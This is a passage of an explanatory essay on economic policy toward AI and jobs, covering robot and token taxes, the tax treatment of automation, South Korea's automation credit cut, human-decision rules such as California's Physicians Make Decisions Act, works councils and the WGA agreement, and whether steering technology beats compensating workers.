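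Now suppose half of every dollar taken from the owners is lost because taxes discourage investment and programs cost money to run. Taking $15 million from the owners then leaves workers with only $57.5 million, so they would do better under the second kind of AI. In this example, steering is better for workers than compensation whenever less than two-thirds of the money reaches them.

Korinek and Stiglitz's formal model takes the extreme case, in which the government can't make transfers and can only influence technology. It should keep adjusting the technology until:

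$$\sum_i \theta_i \, u_i'(c_i) \, \Delta_i = 0$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much a small further adjustment changes person $i$'s earnings, $u_i'(c_i)$ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person, and $\theta_i$ is the weight the government gives them. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so the government accepts some loss of output to raise poorer workers' earnings.

In this basic model, the market produces as much as possible but leaves some people with little, which isn't a market failure in the usual sense. Korinek and Stiglitz then add two market failures. First, firms choose technologies that make workers easier to replace, even when those technologies are somewhat less efficient, because replaceable workers can't bargain for as much. This is a formal version of one premise of the "Turing Trap". Second, firms give too little weight to the meaning and companionship that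 people get from their jobs, because wages don't fully reflect them.

The paper mentions intelligent assistants as an example of labor-friendly innovation, but its results don't always support tools that make workers more productive. When the elasticity of demand is low, progress in an industry reduces demand for its workers. And if labor and capital are hard to substitute for each other, which the authors consider the more plausible case, a government that wants higher wages should prefer innovations that make capital more productive. Such innovations raise wages by making workers scarcer relative to effective capital, whereas making workers more productive has the same effect as adding workers without adding machines.

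In a new version, *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz argue that steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labor, but that beyond some point its benefits shrink and the government should rely more on redistribution.

### What would count as "pro-worker"?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as ones that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". A technology can make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers.

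They illustrate the definition with aircraft mechanics, who need special training and federal certification and typically earn $79,000 a year in the United States. One imaginary AI tool watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. Another recommends tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases.

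Both tools advise a person who does the physical work, so a usage study would probably class both as augmentation. A policy that favored assistants over agents would also treat them alike, even though the first makes the mechanics' training nearly worthless and the second makes it more useful. But the first tool could open the trade to people without that training, as digital maps did for driving, so whether it is bad for workers depends on which workers the government is considering.

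Acemoglu and colleagues blame several market failures for the shortage of pro-worker AI. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their firm depends on what they know. Managers can gain by automating those workers' tasks even if total productivity falls, as long as shareholders' larger share of the output more than makes up for the smaller total. Developers build what such managers will buy, and start-ups build what the large AI companies might buy. The field's ambition to create machines that outdo people at everything also favors automation. However, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes.

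It also argues that AI suits collaboration better than automation, because an automatic system has to be almost flawless while an adviser doesn't. That standard seems too strict. Allianz's pet insurance software passes uncertain claims to a person, so it only has to recognize the cases it can handle.

The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, objected to the concept of pro-worker AI, writing that he didn't know what it was and, after reading the paper, wasn't sure anyone did. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) took up his critique and argued that technology's effects on jobs are too messy for a plan designed in Washington. EIG's *AI* makes a similar point with inventions whose uses nobody foresaw. The microwave oven, for example, began when an engineer's candy bar melted beside a magnetron.

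The history of spreadsheets and cash machines supports the critics. An official in 1980 who subsidized spreadsheets as a tool for accountants would have helped eliminate clerks' jobs. But the objection applies mainly to policies that require officials to pick products. Governments could lower taxes on employment without predicting which software will help workers.

### A clerk or software?

The best-known evidence that American taxes favor machines comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They estimated that taxes take 25.5–33.5% of labor income. The tax rate on the net return from equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best rates would be 18.2% for labor and 26.7% for capital. The best rate for labor is lower mainly because other problems in the labor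 market already hold employment down.

This gap could affect whether an insurer hires a clerk or buys software. Suppose a clerk will take the job for $42,500 a year after tax. The software costs $200,000, loses $40,000 of its value each year, and must earn its owners 8% after tax, or $16,000 in the first year. The table shows what each would cost the insurer in that year.

| Tax rates | Clerk | Software |
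|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $42,500 | $56,000 |
| 25.5% on labor, 5% on capital | $57,000 | $56,800 |
| 18.2% on labor, 26.7% on capital | $52,000 | $61,800 |

Without taxes, employing the clerk would be much cheaper than buying the software, but at the estimated American tax rates the insurer saves about $200 by buying it. In this example of "so-so" automation, the clerk loses a job and society gains almost nothing.

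In this example, the tax on the clerk adds about $14,500 to her cost, while the tax on the software adds about $800 because it applies only to the $16,000 return, not the whole price. Cutting the tax rate on labor would therefore change more decisions of this kind than changing the rate on software by the same amount.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that moving to the best tax rates would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by about the same percentage. If the government couldn't change those rates, a 10% tax on automation would by itself raise employment by 1.1%. The tax would apply only to tasks where people still have an advantage over machines, so it would discourage marginal automation without making established machines more expensive. A tax office would have to identify those tasks, which brings back the critics' objection.

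In 2025 Congress permanently restored companies' ability to deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the effective corporate tax rate on a new investment from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment and from 13.3% to 1.8% for custom software. For software bought entirely with borrowed money, the rate is about −23%, which is a subsidy. These figures come from a different model, so they don't continue the series that ended at 5%. Spending on training employees in firm-specific skills is taxed at 1.8%, the same rate as custom software.

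Letting companies deduct equipment immediately favors machines over workers less than it seems to. ITEP, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, contrasts a company that deducts a $500,000 machine at once with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years and deducts the wages as it pays them. But the second company also keeps its money for longer. At an interest rate of 5%, the ten years of wages cost about $386,000 in today's money and save about $81,000 in corporate tax. The machine costs $500,000 and saves $105,000, so the saving is 21% of the cost in both cases.

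In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) uses this equal treatment to argue that the tax code has no systematic bias against hiring. He adds that payroll taxes mostly reduce workers' take-home pay rather than raise employers' costs. If the clerk in the example would accept lower take-home pay, the payroll tax wouldn't push the insurer toward software. This is the strongest part of his case, but it depends on how many people would turn down the job at that pay.

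His claim that labor and capital face roughly similar tax burdens is less relevant to the insurer's choice. It uses average and top rates, which include taxes on large profits from successful investments. A firm undecided about automating one more task expects no such profit, so the lower marginal rates are the better guide. For Europe, *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that tax changes had driven excessive automation.

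Many users of AI pay for it as a service instead of investing in software. An insurer that pays a monthly fee for chat or buys API access by the token deducts the bill as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages. The insurer benefits from the tax advantages for equipment only indirectly, through cheaper data centers, and those advantages don't favor agents over chat.

### Why the best robot tax may be small or temporary

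Other economists have asked whether taxing machines is a good way to reduce inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) defines "robots" as anything that substitutes for routine workers and complements everyone else, so the term can include software.

The government in their model wants to help routine workers but can see only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, some highly paid workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax avoids part of this problem because it raises routine workers' wages relative to other people's before any income tax applies.

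The best tax in the model is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. Workers who chose routine jobs long ago can't change occupation, so the tax helps them until they retire. Young people can still choose, and a permanent tax would encourage more of them to enter occupations that machines are taking over. The paper also points out that future governments would be tempted to break the promise to end the tax, because each would have its own older workers to help.

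That reasoning fits AI less well than factory robots. It assumes that new workers can move into occupations that machines complement, but American payroll data show the largest employment shortfall among young workers in office jobs exposed to AI. If new workers can't tell which occupations will be safe, ending the tax won't help them choose better.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT estimated the best tax on robots using evidence on how robots had changed wages at different income levels. They put it between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The tax is small partly because income taxes can already redistribute some of the gains. Werning said supporters of a steep tax were "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Costinot and Werning's paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads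 and inequality grows, because by then one more robot may have little further effect on relative wages.

At the top rate of 3.7%, the insurer would pay $7,400 on its $200,000 software, or about $1,500 a year over five years. That would make it hire the clerk, but only because the two options cost almost the same. The tax wouldn't stop a company from automating work that AI does at a tenth of the cost.

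### South Korea's natural experiment

South Korea came close to testing a robot tax in 2018, when it cut a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3% to 1% of the investment for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, and stayed at 7% for small ones. But ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank that opposes robot taxes, says the credit for large companies fell from 7% to 3%.

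Either way the change was only a few percentage points, but Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* that it sharply reduced automation investment in industries with many affected firms. Robot installations fell by 28% compared with the same industries in Japan, ITIF reports. Some firms hired more people instead, but only those that had no trouble raising money. The average effect on employment was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

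A government can therefore slow the adoption of machines without creating a measurable number of jobs. Firms that buy fewer robots may produce less or invest elsewhere. The Korean result also concerns factory equipment, which a company has to install somewhere. PwC's *Korea, Republic of* notes that the country merged its investment credits into a single scheme in 2021.

Firms can buy AI services from abroad more easily than they can move factory robots. Michel argues that a tax on computing power would send AI development offshore and raise costs at each stage of production as one firm's AI became an input to another's. A tax on the use of AI would be harder to avoid than one on data centers, because a customer such as the insurer would owe it wherever the model ran. But the insurer could still send its claims to a contractor in another country, which might use the same model.

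### Rules about who decides

A government can also reserve certain decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can refuse a request as medically unnecessary.

The law protects patients from refusals by software and wasn't designed to save jobs. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its software recommends refusing 800. Reviewing those refusals would take physicians about 200 hours a month at 15 minutes each, slightly more than one full-time job, but only about 13 hours at one minute each. The insurer can still automate the approvals, and the law reserves no work for clerks.

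The usual objection to rules that reserve a decision for a person is that the person may spend only a minute reviewing each case, which adds a salary without adding much judgment. Even a careful reviewer can make results worse if the AI is better at the task, as in the experiment with fake hotel reviews. The case for such rules is stronger where people want someone to be accountable for the decision, or where the reviewer has information the software lacks.

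The European Union's AI Act takes a looser approach. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The high-risk list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles home insurance claims. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

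Disclosure rules leave employers free to automate but make the consequences easier to see. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers, on its form for announcing mass layoffs, whether automation contributed and, if so, which technology. Employers judge the cause themselves, so their answers can be self-serving. The form also doesn't cover companies that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in Congress that would have employers also report positions they decided not to fill because of AI.

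### Bargaining and public money

Governments can let workers negotiate over new technology, so that officials don't have to define augmentation. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights separate from those of a trade union. Employers must consult the council before introducing AI, and it can call in an expert at the employer's expense. Employers need its agreement to introduce any system that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, the council can force it to negotiate compensation but can't forbid the cuts.

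A works council's right over monitoring can depend on how AI is deployed, especially on whether the employer can see records of its use. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block an employer from allowing ChatGPT. Employees used the chatbot in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see the records. An employer would be much more likely to need the council's agreement for an AI agent that handles insurance claims and logs every step in the company's own system, or for a company chatbot whose logs managers can read.

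Hollywood's screenwriters won more specific rules after their strike in 2023. Under the agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the studios, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if AI produced any material they are given. Writers can use AI if the studio consents.

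The same agreement set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which protects writers' jobs far more directly than the AI rules do, though it can't make studios order more series. Such a minimum also depends on a strong union and a clearly defined craft, and most claims offices have neither. This fits the history of machine tools, in which union members had no clear job losses while other workers did.

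*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* recommends giving workers more say and also some legal control over their expertise. A company that trained a model on its best employees' work would then at least have to pay them for using it.

The paper's other main suggestion is to use public money, especially in health care and education. Government insurance programs paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so they could, for example, pay for more treatment by nurse practitioners supported by AI. Governments have changed hospital technology before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage the use of electronic health records, the share of American hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

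That precedent shows that public money can spread a product quickly. It is weaker evidence that officials can choose products that raise demand for labor, because it is easy to check whether a hospital has electronic records but harder to predict whether a tool for nurses will lead to more nurses or fewer. Research grants may also be too small. Acemoglu and colleagues think the roughly $3 billion a year the federal government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference, but it is about 0.2% of the $1.4 trillion in total AI spending forecast for 2027 in one optimistic projection cited by Michel. Grants would probably achieve most in areas that companies neglect, such as how to design AI so that people working with it catch its mistakes.

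### Would compensation cost less?

Governments could instead let firms automate freely and compensate the people who lose out. When AI does a task far more cheaply than a person, preventing its use wastes a lot of output, and even an inefficient transfer might leave workers better off. When the saving is tiny, as with the insurer's $200, there is little to share, and keeping the clerk costs almost nothing. Steering therefore makes most sense when automation saves little, and compensation when it saves a lot.

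Compensation also has gaps. Severance and unemployment insurance go to people who have lost a job, but much of the evidence on AI so far concerns young people who didn't get hired. A program would have to support them without anyone knowing which job they would otherwise have had. Money also doesn't replace the social standing and companionship a job provides.

*Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's own summary of the research, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, treats the two approaches as stages. Steering would come first, giving time to build institutions for an economy that needs less labor. One of these institutions might be a basic income that starts small and grows with the economy's income from sources other than work.

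### Could a rule target the channel?

A tax on tokens, which politicians and commentators have suggested in several countries, is probably the closest thing to a tax on agents. Agents generate far more text than chat does, so their users would pay most of it. But an API pipeline that labels a claim form "complete" produces a single word, so its operator might owe almost nothing, even if the pipeline has taken over a clerk's task. The tax would discourage long outputs, whether or not they replaced any human work.

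Companies could easily avoid a ban on agents or a requirement to license them. A company could add an approval button and call its agent an assistant, or break the job into a series of API calls. It could also give its staff a faster chatbot and cut just as many jobs without the rule applying.

Deployment channels are a more sensible basis for rules about safety and accountability, because an agent can act before anyone reviews its work. A government could reasonably require a record of what the agent did and a way to stop it. But the rule would work better if it applied to any system that can act without approval, whatever the product is called.

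Disclosure rules should also cover how firms deploy AI. If large employers had to report hiring and departures along with whether they used AI through chat, APIs or agents, researchers could compare similar firms directly. The reports would have to include contractors' staff as well as employees.
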